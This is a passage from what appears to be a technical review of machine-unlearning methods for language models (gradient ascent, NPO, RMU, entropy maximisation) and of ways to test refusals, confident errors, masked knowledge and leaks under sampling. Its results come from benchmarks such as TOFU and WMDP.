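$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_f)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y_f\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_f\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

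Writing r for the ratio inside the brackets, differentiation gives the GA gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_f\mid x)\right]$$

At the start, r and the weight are both 1, so the first step is identical to GA. With β at 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the weight falls to 0.67 when the old answer is a thousand times less likely than before, and to 0.18 when it is ten billion times less likely. A 20-word answer becomes about ten billion times less likely if the probability of each word falls from 0.95 to 0.30.

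NPO's weight changes the size of the gradient for any one answer but not its direction, so NPO still moves probability to the next most likely answer. This is why the model answered "Fatima Al-Sabah" for the author from Kuwait City.

Forgetting can stall because the push fades. Yuan and colleagues ran NPO with a retain term for ten passes over the questions about two TOFU authors. The average probability of the words in the true answers fell from 0.89 after one pass to 0.10 after four and 0.02 after ten. The replies showed much less forgetting. From the fourth pass onwards, ROUGE stayed between 0.41 and 0.45, and 20% to 30% of the replies still entailed the right answer.

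Repeated deletion requests cause the opposite problem. When Yuan and colleagues removed two authors at a time, NPO's Model Utility fell to zero within a few requests, although NPO had worked when forgetting 20 authors at once. They attribute this to using the model left by each request as the reference for the next, which resets the ratio to 1 and restarts training at full strength. Keeping the original model as the reference stabilised the results, but the developer has to store a model that still contains everything people asked to have removed.

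Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, drop the reference model altogether. They set the strength of the push on each word of the old text by how confidently the current model still predicts that word:

$$w = \beta\,\frac{p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+(1-p)^{\beta}}$$

With β at 2, a word with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 1.98, a word at 0.5 gets 1, and a word at 0.1 gets 0.02. Training therefore concentrates on what the model still remembers and mostly leaves alone what it has already lost. The paper uses "self-calibrated" to describe the strength of the training updates. It doesn't test whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy after unlearning, and the loss still doesn't specify a new answer.

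### Representation misdirection

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works inside the model instead of on its output probabilities. Li and colleagues introduced it together with WMDP. As a model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model so that forget-set text produces activations close to a meaningless target:

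$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert M_\theta^{(l)}(t;x) - c\,u\big\rVert_2^2\right]$$

M is the activation at layer l for token t, L(x) is the number of tokens in the text, u is a random direction, and c sets how far the target lies along u. A retain term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model.

The changes are small and quick to make. For BLUR, a variant of RMU, Gu and colleagues steered layer 7 of a 32-layer model and updated only layers 5 to 7, using at most 150 batches of four texts. RMU took about four minutes on two graphics cards, compared with 25 minutes for SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no reference model.

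The RMU loss does not specify what the model should answer. The later layers receive activations that carry no usable information about the subject, but they can still produce grammatical English. This is probably why RMU models give fluent but invented answers, such as the description of the painkiller Vioxx. An NPO model asked the same question produced a string of abnormal repeated tokens.

RMU doesn't work equally well in every setting. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) applied it to the small model Phi-1.5 on TOFU. The model's replies still had a ROUGE score of 0.70 against the answers it was meant to forget, compared with 0.22 after NPO.

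### Peaked scores on hazardous biology

The clearest evidence of overconfidence after suppression comes from tests that Gu and colleagues published in 2026. They tested mainly Zephyr 7B, a chat model based on Mistral 7B, on the biology questions of WMDP. The first token of a multiple-choice reply determines which option the model picks, so they measured the entropy of that token over the whole vocabulary.

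After GA and NPO, the entropy was extremely low. The researchers also compared the ten highest raw scores for the first token. The GA and NPO models gave very high scores to a few tokens, which were often rare or irrelevant to the question. The original and RMU models had lower, more even scores.

A model that knows the answer should have low entropy. Low entropy becomes overconfidence when the answers are wrong, as NPO's mostly were. In the same paper's tests on a second model, with 8 billion parameters, NPO cut accuracy on the biology questions from 71.1% to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, yet the model's output distribution was sharper than before. The peaks in the distribution also distort multiple-choice tests, since they can lead a model to pick an added "I don't know" option regardless of the option's wording.

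Some of the Zephyr models lost general abilities as well as their knowledge of biology. On a set of general knowledge questions, the original model gave 1,591 correct answers, the RMU model 1,597 and the NPO model 53. Three related models, including one trained with a version of GA, also scored exactly 53, and all four failed every instruction-following test. The identical scores suggest that none of the four produced usable replies, and that 53 is the score such output gets.

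Other NPO models are much less damaged. Yang and colleagues ran NPO without a retain term on the same Zephyr model, training only the layers that RMU changes. Accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 62.7% on the biology questions and from 58.1% to 56.9% on the general exam MMLU. GA reduced both to about 25%. Gu and colleagues used an NPO model they had downloaded, so their peaked scores show what happens when NPO training goes far enough to remove the knowledge, but not that every NPO run produces such scores.

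### Why the scores peak

Gu and colleagues give a theoretical explanation in an appendix. The GA loss has no lower bound, so the model can always reduce it by making the old answer less probable. It can do this by lowering the old token's score or by raising the scores of other tokens. Because the loss does not favour sensible tokens over irrelevant ones, the model can satisfy the objective by becoming extremely sure of an arbitrary token, which also damages its general knowledge.

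They extend the argument to NPO and claim that its loss also grows without limit once the old answer is much less likely than in the reference model. But in their own formula, the loss approaches (2/β) log 1 = 0 as the ratio of the two likelihoods approaches zero, and the training signal fades. The stalled forgetting on TOFU fits a fading signal but not unlimited growth.

The rest of the argument applies to NPO. The ratio falls whether the old token loses score or unrelated tokens gain it, so NPO can also raise arbitrary tokens, though its updates shrink once the old answer is suppressed.

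The appendix doesn't explain why rare tokens gain the most probability on WMDP. Based on the three-answer example, a plausible wrong answer should gain most, as it did on TOFU. The difference may come from the forget sets. TOFU's is a list of short answers, while WMDP's consists of whole scientific papers, and suppression penalises every word in them. Training therefore pushes common words down at many positions, but not tokens that never occur in the papers. No one has tested this explanation.

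### Five novels instead of nine

Suppression can also make the model wrong about subjects that were not in the forget set. Yevgeny Grimkov, another invented TOFU author, has published nine novels. After Yuan and colleagues used NPO with a retain term to remove ten other authors, the model replied that Grimkov had published five. It then listed six titles, including two repeats, and none of them appear in the reference answer.

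The retain set contained Grimkov, so the model had trained on the right answer throughout. The error barely lowers the ROUGE score. Only "nine" has changed, so the reply contains seven of the reference answer's eight words in the right order and scores 0.875.

The same method can produce a confident denial. After it removed 20 authors, the model no longer named Jordan Sinclair when asked about the romance author from Kingston, Jamaica, and replied that no renowned romance authors come from Kingston and that the genre isn't well represented in Jamaica. Answering "I don't know" would have been over-abstention, but this reply misinforms the user about both Jamaica and Sinclair.

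On the task of forgetting ten authors, the entailment score for the retained authors was 0.29, so fewer than three in ten replies contained only what the reference supports. Refusal training with the answer preservation loss scored 0.65 on the same task.

Yuan and colleagues found more damage when they tested Llama 3 8B on 20 real people. The table gives the suppression results, with entropy maximisation (ME+GD) in the last row. As before, Model Utility covers neighbours left out of the unlearning data.

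| Method | Model Utility (neighbours) | Forget Efficacy | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.6145 | 0.3040 | 0.5108 | 0.3611 | 0.7551 | 0.6384 |
| GA+GD | 0.2436 | 0.8969 | 0.0744 | 0.3929 | 0.2714 | 0.5880 |
| GA+KL | 0.1281 | 0.8556 | 0.0079 | 0.2546 | 0.2403 | 0.5839 |
| NPO+GD | 0.2144 | 0.6756 | 0.0000 | 0.3415 | 0.6929 | 0.5349 |
| NPO+KL | 0.1546 | 0.7000 | 0.0000 | 0.3366 | 0.6710 | 0.5180 |
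| ME+GD | 0.4901 | 0.9312 | 0.4851 | 0.3121 | 0.6952 | 0.6248 |

NPO+GD affected the model's answers about the neighbours almost as much as its answers about the people it was supposed to forget. ROUGE was 0.54 for the neighbours and 0.51 for the forgotten people, but entailment scores were only 0.13 and 0.07. Yuan and colleagues describe such answers as relevant but incorrect. GA+GD separated the two groups better, with a ROUGE of 0.65 for the neighbours and almost zero for the forgotten people, but it cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) by nearly two thirds.

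A TriviaQA score of exactly zero is suspicious, since even a badly damaged model should get a few questions right. The NPO models may have stopped answering in a form that the scoring accepts. With LoRA, the mathematics scores of GA+GD and both NPO methods recovered, but GA+KL's fell further, to 0.01. The trivia scores stayed low for all four, with GA+GD reaching only 0.12 on TriviaQA and NPO+GD 0.02, whereas LoRA had largely repaired the trivia losses from refusal training.

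### Training toward maximum uncertainty

Entropy maximisation removes the runner-up problem by giving the forget term a definite target. Yuan and colleagues train the model to predict every next token in the forget set as if it were choosing at random from its whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of K tokens, the loss measures how far each prediction P_t is from the uniform distribution U_K, averaged over the T tokens of a question and its answer:

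$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ME}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t\,\Vert\,U_K\big)\right] = \log K - \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(P_t)\right]$$

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and H is entropy. Since log K is a constant, minimising the loss is the same as maximising entropy. In the three-answer example, each answer would end up with a probability of one third, giving an entropy of 1.10 nats. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its maximum entropy is about 10.4 nats.

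Yuan and colleagues chose this target because a model with random weights, which has no information about the forget set, behaves this way. The loss also can't fall below zero, whereas GA's can decrease without limit. ME+GD combines this loss with ordinary training on the retain set and weights the forget term by a factor α, which they set to 0.1 for TOFU and 0.5 for the real people.

This preserved the model's other knowledge far better than GA or NPO did. In the test on real people, Model Utility was 0.4901, about twice that of GA+GD or NPO+GD, and the TriviaQA score fell only from 0.5108 to 0.4851. On the task of forgetting ten TOFU authors, the entailment score for the retained authors was 0.82. The method also withstood repeated deletion requests, including the series of small ones on which NPO collapsed. However, the TruthfulQA score fell from 0.3611 to 0.3121, lower than after GA+GD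 or NPO+GD.

The model produces gibberish on forgotten subjects. When Yuan and colleagues asked about Takashi Nakamura's books, it repeated a single Cyrillic letter. A nearly uniform distribution doesn't give varied text if the model always picks the most likely token, because some token is always slightly ahead. The change was abrupt. After one pass over the forget set, the model still gave the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents word for word. After two passes, it replied with fragments from several languages.

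Forget Efficacy doesn't penalise gibberish, which shares no words with the true answer and doesn't imply it. ME+GD therefore has the highest score in the table, 0.9312. A high score shows that the old answer is gone, but not whether the reply is helpful.

The method also doesn't teach the model to admit ignorance. In 2026, Gu and colleagues found that an ME+GD model declined only 3.58% of questions in WMDP's biology forget set, compared with 1.85% for the original model. This is because the training target is a uniform distribution, which gives the opening of "I don't know" no more probability than any other string of tokens. High entropy accurately signals that the model has no answer, but a user who reads only the text can't see the entropy.

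*Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) trains models toward the uniform distribution on text they generate themselves, which makes them produce gibberish, while ordinary training preserves one chosen field, such as medicine. At run time, the system measures how close the output distribution is to uniform and, if it is close enough, replaces the gibberish with a fixed refusal. A 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained this way gave harmful replies to 0.0% of one set of jailbreak prompts, down from 52.5%, and its average score on medical multiple-choice tests hardly changed (0.36, compared with 0.37). A check like this could not catch a confident wrong answer from a GA or NPO model, because the shape of the distribution does not show that the answer is wrong.

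Sasaki and colleagues' method makes the model forget everything outside the chosen field, so they consider it less suitable for general-purpose models. The refusal also comes from a check in the surrounding software, and anyone who runs the model without that check gets gibberish.

### The opposite objective

Scholten and colleagues train entropy in the other direction, to prevent leaks that appear only when a model samples its replies at random, as deployed chat models usually do. Many tests instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. If the old answer keeps a probability of 0.02, a greedy test will never show it, but a user who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once.

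Scholten and colleagues tested Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model, which appeared to leak nothing under greedy decoding on a set of questions about the books. They sampled many replies to each question and calculated an upper limit on the probability that the next reply would leak. The limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The true rates may be lower because the bound is cautious, but the sampled replies did contain right answers.

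Their remedy adds two entropy terms to an existing unlearning loss, in their tests NPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\bar H\big] + \lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\bar H\big], \qquad \lambda_f>0,\; \lambda_r<0$$

H̄ is the average entropy of the next-token predictions over a text. The positive λ_f makes the model more certain on the forget set, and the small negative λ_r keeps its replies varied elsewhere. The model also uses greedy decoding whenever its average confidence in a reply exceeds a threshold. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, stronger training on the forget set brought the variation between sampled replies close to zero and barely changed general usefulness.

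In this method, NPO lowers the probability of the old answer, and the entropy term deliberately concentrates probability on whatever is left, which entropy maximisation tries to avoid. In the three-answer example, the best wrong answer would go from 0.83 towards 1. The model's most likely replies changed little, with a ROUGE of 0.20 on the forget set compared with 0.22 after plain NPO. If the most likely reply is an invention, users will get it almost every time. Scholten and colleagues didn't test whether the replies were true, because they were measuring leaks.

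Scholten and colleagues' objective makes sense for a password or an identity number, where a single leaked sample does the harm and people are unlikely to rely on a wrong value. For a person's biography or a medical question, a consistent, confident falsehood is harder to detect than answers that change with every attempt. Entropy maximisation should also prevent leaks under sampling, since a uniform distribution makes the old answer very unlikely, but their comparison did not include it and covered only GA (with and without a retain term), RMU and NPO.

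## Testing what the model says about forgotten matters

A low word overlap between a model's reply and the old answer doesn't show why the old answer is missing, so a test has to sort the replies by kind, check whether the model keeps refusing, and look for knowledge it still has but declines to give. At each step, the developer should put the same questions to the model from before unlearning, because models that haven't been through unlearning also decline some questions and guess at others.

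### Sorting the first replies

The tester first asks the model open-ended questions about the forget set, then sorts the replies into four groups (declined, invented, correct and unreadable) and reports the size of each. The usual automatic scores all merge some of these groups.

ROUGE, for example, also counts words of the reference answer that only repeat the question. TOFU's reference answer about the author from Kuwait City has 23 words if "Al-Kuwaiti" counts as two, and most of them are of this kind. These are the scores of four possible replies:

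| Reply | Kind | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| "The author's name is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" | Correct | 0.30 |
| Fatima Al-Sabah, with the birthplace and date repeated | Invented | 0.39 |
| "I don't know" | Declined | 0 |
| One Cyrillic letter, over and over | Unreadable | 0 |

The reply with the invented name scores higher than the reply with the true name because it repeats more of the question. The refusal and the gibberish get the same score.

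Averages over a whole forget set have the same weakness. Sun and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B forget ten people from Wikipedia. They tested WHP+, a form of replacement training from *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) that uses passages about other people with the target's name inserted. The WHP+ model had a ROUGE of 21 out of 100 and declined 9% of the questions. A second model, trained with their own method, DF-MCQ, had a ROUGE only 10 points lower, at 11, but declined 93%.

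An entailment check comes closer to testing whether a reply is true. A separate language model, trained for the task, labels a pair of texts "entailment" if one implies the other, "contradiction" if one rules out the other, and "neutral" otherwise. Yuan and colleagues report the label "contradiction" for the reply about Fatima Al-Sabah. Their entailment score, however, is only the share of replies labeled "entailment", so on the forget set a model that declines every question and a model that invents every answer both score about zero.

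Also recording whether a reply contradicts the reference answer should separate most invented answers from refusals, since "I don't know" contradicts nothing in it. A single label would still be inadequate for mixed replies. The list of Takashi Nakamura's books with two real titles and two invented ones is partly a leak and partly a hallucination.

Unreadable replies need a check of their own. Yuan and colleagues use token entropy, which measures how varied the tokens in a reply are:

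$$\text{TE} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(w_i)\log_2 f(w_i)}{\log_2 n}$$

Here n is the length of the reply in tokens, m is the number of different tokens in it, and f(w) is the fraction of its tokens that are w. A reply that repeats one letter scores 0, and a reply in which every token is different scores 1. The measure detects repetition but can miss other nonsense, such as a string of fragments from several languages, whose tokens are also varied. Someone still has to read a sample of the replies, or have a strong language model judge them.

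### Finding the refusals

Gu and colleagues detect refusals by matching each reply against a list of common phrases such as "I don't know" and "unable to answer", and words such as "sorry" and "unclear". To check this detector, they had GPT-4.1 mini label 4,000 replies from four unlearning methods. Going by those labels, 87.6% of the replies the detector flagged were refusals, and it found 90.6% of all refusals. It also flagged 2.3% of non-refusals, so a measured refusal rate of 1% or 2% could consist entirely of replies wrongly flagged as refusals.

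A phrase list also has to match the refusals the model learned. The refusals Maini and colleagues supply with TOFU include "I'm drawing a blank on that one" and "That's something I need to look up". A detector made for more formal wording may miss both.

Gu and colleagues' list also groups "I can't answer" with "I don't know", although only the second is an admission of ignorance. A developer who wants the model to be honest about what it has lost should count the two separately.

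### What the truth ratio measures

The truth ratio, which Maini and colleagues introduced with TOFU, doesn't use the model's replies at all. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to a set of prepared answers:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

In the formula, q is the question, ã is a rewording of the right answer, and â₁ to â_N are wrong answers with a similar sentence structure. The exponents adjust for the number of tokens in each answer, so that long answers don't score low merely because of their length. A ratio well below 1 means that the model gives the right answer a much higher length-adjusted probability than the average wrong one, and a ratio near 1 means that the two are about equal.

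The ratio is based on the probabilities a model assigns to answers, not on the text it generates, so it can't separate refusals from invented answers, but it can reveal leftover knowledge. A model trained to refuse has a low ratio if it still gives the true answer a much higher probability than false ones, even if it replies "I don't know" to every question.

The average in the numerator can also hide a confident error. Suppose the reworded right answer has a length-adjusted probability of 0.40, one wrong answer has 0.80 and four others have 0.10 each. The wrong answers average 0.24, so the ratio is 0.60, which suggests that the model retains the fact even though it gives one wrong answer twice the probability of the right one. *GUARD* (2025) uses the geometric mean of the wrong answers instead, which lowers the ratio in this example to 0.38. Ratios from papers that use different formulas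 are therefore not comparable.

Researchers also disagree about what the ratio should be after unlearning. Yuan and colleagues expect a model without the relevant knowledge to assign right and wrong answers about equal probability, so their score for the forget set rewards ratios near 1. In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, however, TOFU's retrained model had more extreme ratios than an unlearned model whose ratios clustered near 1. This is plausible, since a model can assign one profession a higher probability than another even for an author absent from its training data.

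Forget quality, the p-value that Mekala and colleagues used to score AltPO, does not require choosing an ideal value. It comes from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of ratios on the forget set with that of the retrained model. Maini and colleagues checked the test by comparing models retrained without 2, 10 or 20 authors. On authors that neither model in a pair had seen, the p-values were between 0.77 and 0.99, so the test correctly found no significant difference between the models.

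Forget quality still depends on the wording of the reference answer. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compared the probabilities of the original answers with those of reworded versions and found that forget quality changed significantly depending on which were used. One likely reason is that suppression targets a particular wording, and the probabilities of other wordings of the same fact fall by different amounts. Developers who report forget quality should therefore calculate it with more than one wording.

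### Asking again

A refusal is of little use if the model withdraws it when a user presses the point. Gu and colleagues measure this with a second round of questions on about 1,200 items from the biology part of WMDP. Their rejection rate (RR) is the share of the questions that the model declines at first. They then return to the declined questions, keep the conversation so far, and ask the model whether it is really sure that it doesn't know, with only "Yes" or "No" allowed as an answer. A refusal holds if the model answers "Yes" or declines again. They call the share that holds QAMRC, short for Q&A multi-turn rejection consistency, and multiply the two figures to get the rejection rate after two rounds (RR2R):

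$$\text{QAMRC} = \frac{\text{questions declined in both rounds}}{\text{questions declined in the first round}}, \qquad \text{RR2R} = \text{RR}\times\text{QAMRC}$$

The results below are for Zephyr 7B. The last column divides RR2R by RR.

| Model | RR (%) | RR2R (%) | Refusals that held (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.85 | 1.53 | 83 |
| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 | 14 |
| ME+GD | 3.58 | 3.10 | 87 |
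| BLUR | 8.76 | 6.64 | 76 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.41 | 26.17 | 41 |

In the last row, Gu and colleagues removed the knowledge with RMU and then trained the model to refuse. It declined about 760 of 1,200 questions (63%) in the first round, which would look like success to a developer who asked only once. After one mild question, it refused again on only about 314 of those 760, dropping nearly three in five of its refusals.

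QAMRC means little without the rejection rate. ME+GD has the highest share of lasting refusals in the table, but it declined only about 43 of 1,200 questions. The 14% for RMU is based on about 16 refusals, few enough that the detector's errors could account for all of them. Gu and colleagues also asked the questions with an instruction to refuse when unsure, and suppressed models still seldom declined.

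Withdrawing a refusal does not leak the answer, because the second round allows only "Yes" or "No". A model that answers "No" only claims to know the answer. After RMU, it probably had little left to reveal. The harm is that a user now believes the model is withholding information.

The wording of the refusals may explain part of the instability. For refusal training, Gu and colleagues wrote ten refusals, including "I'm not able to discuss topics related to biological warfare or bioterrorism". That refusal isn't a statement of ignorance, so answering "No" to the second question doesn't contradict it. They didn't run the test with refusals that only admit ignorance, so the size of this effect is unknown.

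The second question also favours models that tend to answer "Yes", because "Yes" always counts as standing by the refusal. When Sun and colleagues asked their WHP+ model yes-or-no questions about the people it had been trained to forget, it answered "Yes" to every one, whether or not that was correct. A tester can control for this by adding a reversed question, such as whether the model knows the answer after all, and counting only the refusals that the model stands by in both answers.

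A two-round test also covers only a short conversation. When Gu and colleagues tested their own method, ReVa, over five rounds of reworded questions, its rejection rate fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth.

### Knowledge behind the refusal

A model that consistently refuses to answer questions about a forgotten matter can still have knowledge of it. To check, the tester asks about the same matter in a form that doesn't allow the model to decline, usually a question with four answer options.

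Gu and colleagues found masked knowledge this way after IDK+AP, which is refusal training with a loss that protects retained answers. They report exact figures for an 8-billion-parameter model, named Llama 3 8B in their table and Qwen3 8B in their text. After IDK+AP, its rejection rate rose from 5.92% to 15.01%, while its accuracy went from 71.09% to 70.70%. A model that knew 61% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. Refusal training changed what the model said about the subject but left almost all of its knowledge in place.

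After one follow-up question in the second round, the IDK+AP model maintained only 35.46% of its refusals, so its rejection rate over both rounds was 5.3%. The original model declined far fewer questions at first but maintained 94.12% of its refusals, so its rate was 5.6%. IDK+AP therefore had almost no effect on how often this model declined after the follow-up.

Replacement training needs the same check, because an invented answer can also hide a true one. The WHP+ model of Sun and colleagues gave wrong answers to many open questions. When they offered it five options, it chose the right one 36.73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 74.26% before unlearning. Accuracy varied widely between people. Sun and colleagues had unlearned the ten people in pairs, and for one pair the accuracy was 71.79%, higher than the original model's 48.72%. The average is therefore little evidence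 that the model had forgotten that pair.

Yes-or-no questions test whether a model recognises a fact when someone states it, but they need false statements as well as true ones. The WHP+ model answered "Yes" to every statement, so it scored perfectly on the true ones and zero on the false ones, and its accuracy did not show what it knew. Sun and colleagues also found that this tendency grew with stronger training. Across their runs, the share of "Yes" answers had a correlation of 0.84 with how well the model kept the facts out of its answers to open questions.

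A low multiple-choice score needs the same caution. A model that always picks the same letter scores about 25% on four-option questions, whatever it knows, and suppression can leave a model with that kind of preference. The DF-MCQ model chose the right option out of five only 18.86% of the time and gave all options nearly equal probability, but DF-MCQ trains the model to equalize these probabilities, so this test repeats the training task. The yes-or-no questions are better evidence because they were not part of the training. The model agreed with 78% of the true statements and about 58% to 66% of the false ones, so some knowledge may have survived, although there were only 23 true statements.

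### An "I don't know" option and its controls

Multiple-choice tests can also measure abstention by adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. Gu and colleagues call the share of questions on which the model picks this option the choose-IDK rate (CIR). At first they always put the option last, as E. The 8-billion-parameter model picked it on 12.14% of the biology questions before unlearning and on 71.01% after NPO, so it seemed to have learned to recognize when it didn't know the answer.

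To check whether the models chose option E for its wording or its position, the researchers replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California", and measured how often each model chose it, the choose-other rate (COR). The NPO model chose it on 71.12% of the questions; it preferred the last option regardless of its content. The original model chose it only 2.36% of the time, so it had been responding to the words.

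In a further test, they shuffled the special option among all five positions. A model that always picks the same letter will then choose the special option in about one question in five. The table gives the results; the paper does not name the model tested.

| Model | Chose "I don't know" (%) | Chose the irrelevant sentence (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.87 | 3.69 | 6.18 |
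| IDK+AP | 22.36 | 19.61 | 2.75 |
| RMU | 18.32 | 15.51 | 2.81 |
| GA with a retain term | 19.71 | 17.88 | 1.83 |
| NPO | 19.24 | 17.65 | 1.59 |
| SimNPO | 20.77 | 19.87 | 0.90 |

None of the unlearning methods taught the model to choose "I don't know" because it didn't know the answer. All five unlearned models chose that option about as often as chance would predict. The difference between the columns measures how much the choice depends on the option's meaning, and it was largest before unlearning. NPO's difference of 1.59 points is within ordinary sampling error for a test of about 1,200 questions.

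The format of the question can matter as much as the position of the option. Gu and colleagues also made small changes to the prompt, such as labelling the options with lower-case letters or with words like "alpha" and "mu". On Zephyr, the share of "I don't know" choices had a standard deviation across these versions of 1.12 points before unlearning, 12.13 after RMU and 22.67 after RMU with refusal training. An honest model should vary a little, because one version tells it to choose "I don't know" if it isn't confident, but the spread after unlearning is much too wide for a result from a single prompt to be reliable.

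### Abstention before unlearning

Ordinary models also abstain for reasons that have little to do with ignorance. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic problems whose correct answer was always "True" or "False", then added "Unknown" as a third option. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the problems. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4 nano chose it for 69.4% of the problems in one set, and its accuracy on that set fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. Ling and colleagues call this effect abstention inflation.

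When "Triangular" or "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown", the models chose the random word almost as often, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. This makes the control with the irrelevant sentence harder to interpret. A model that picks a meaningless option may be guessing by position, or it may be using the only option that isn't a definite answer to express doubt. Shuffling the options separates the two, because a model using that option to express doubt will still choose it in its new position, which the NPO model did not do.

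Ling and colleagues then removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, and the researchers conclude that the models could have answered all along. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that could answer a third of the problems and guessed on the rest, with a 50% chance of being right, would also score about 66%. The models probably couldn't answer many of the problems they abstained on, but could answer a substantial minority.

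The effect was small on four-option questions, where adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 points. Tests on WMDP, which has four options, should therefore be affected less than yes-or-no tests with a third answer. Among the instruction-tuned Gemma models that Ling and colleagues compared, the effect was stronger in small models than in large ones, and most unlearning research uses small models.

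The abstention rate after unlearning means little until the tester subtracts the rate before it. Before unlearning, the 8-billion-parameter model already declined 5.92% of the open questions and chose "I don't know" for 12.14% of the multiple-choice ones. IDK+AP raised the open-question rate by about nine points and lowered the multiple-choice rate to 9.77%.

### Sampling many replies

All of these tests give misleading results if they use only one reply per question. Many testers use greedy decoding because it gives the same reply every time, although deployed models usually sample their replies. Scholten and colleagues sampled 1,024 replies to a single TOFU question from models that had unlearned it by different methods. Models with identical scores under greedy decoding had very different ranges of replies.

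If each reply either leaks the old answer or doesn't, the tester can calculate an upper limit on the leak rate. For S leaks in n sampled replies, the limit is:

$$M_{\text{bin}} = B(1-\alpha;\; S+1,\; n-S)$$

B is a quantile of the beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions, and α is the accepted risk that the true rate is above the limit. If none of the replies leak, the formula reduces to 1 − α^(1/n). With α at 5%, it gives:

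| Sampled replies, none of which leak | Upper limit on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |

A model that leaks most of the time can therefore still give one clean reply. This is how the Harry Potter model could look clean until Scholten and colleagues sampled its replies.

For scores such as ROUGE that can take any value between 0 and 1, Scholten and colleagues suggest summarising the sampled scores by their mean plus twice their standard deviation. This penalises models that usually reveal nothing but sometimes reveal a lot. For GA, with and without a retain term, the mean score agreed with the greedy result, but the scores of individual replies varied considerably.

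*Leak@k* (2025) objects that measures like these score one reply at a time and then average, whereas a determined user asks repeatedly and needs only one success. Suppose one model always gives a false answer that repeats a third of the reference's words, and another gives the whole true answer once in a hundred replies and otherwise nothing. Their mean ROUGE scores are 0.33 and 0.01. Adding twice the standard deviation leaves the first at 0.33 and raises the second to about 0.21, so the harmless model looks worse on both measures. Yet someone who asks the second model a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting the true answer.

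The objection applies less to the upper limit on the leak rate, because the tester can use that limit to calculate the risk over repeated attempts. If the limit is 0.3% per reply, the chance of at least one leak in a hundred tries could be as high as about 25%, which may be acceptable for the plot of a novel but not for a home address.

Rare leaks can be complete because sampling the first token of an answer can make the rest much more likely. *Leak@k* gives an example in which the old answer starts with the digit 1, and the model becomes much more confident in the rest once it has sampled that digit. If the first token has a probability of 5% and the next two have 95% each, greedy decoding will never show the answer, but about one sampled reply in 22 will contain all of it.

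Refusals also vary from one sample to the next. Ling and colleagues repeated the problems on which their models had abstained, and the models abstained in all three new attempts on 66.1% of them. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 8%, so most abstentions were stable, but about a third were not. A tester should therefore sample each forget-set question repeatedly and record the share of replies that decline, invent, leak or make no sense. A greedy test may not distinguish a question that the model always declines from one that it declines in 70 of 100 samples and answers with an invention in the other 30.

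Sampling 1,024 replies to each of 1,200 questions produces over 1.2 million replies, far too many to read. A tester can start with a hundred per question, which is enough to put an upper bound of 3% on the leak rate if none of them leaks, and draw more for questions where a rare leak would do serious harm. The replies then have to be sorted automatically. If the detector wrongly flags 2.3% of ordinary replies as refusals, a question the model never declines will still show about two refusals per hundred replies.

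## Testing for lost answers and new errors on retained knowledge

A fall in accuracy on questions about retained knowledge shows that unlearning did some damage, but not what kind. The model may now decline questions it used to answer, answer them wrongly, or reply in a form that the scorer can't parse.

Each cause needs a different fix. If the model refuses too often, the developer can add retain data about close neighbours of the forgotten knowledge, or a retain term that discourages refusals, such as the answer preservation loss. If the answers are false, the forget term has probably damaged neighbouring knowledge, so the developer has to weaken it or stop training earlier. If the model has lost only the expected answer format, adding general instruction examples to the retain set or using a more tolerant scorer may be enough.

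### Two models with the same accuracy

The table uses invented figures for illustration. It shows one model before unlearning and two unlearned versions, each tested on the same 200 retained questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Unreadable | Accuracy | Over-abstention rate | Error rate among answered |
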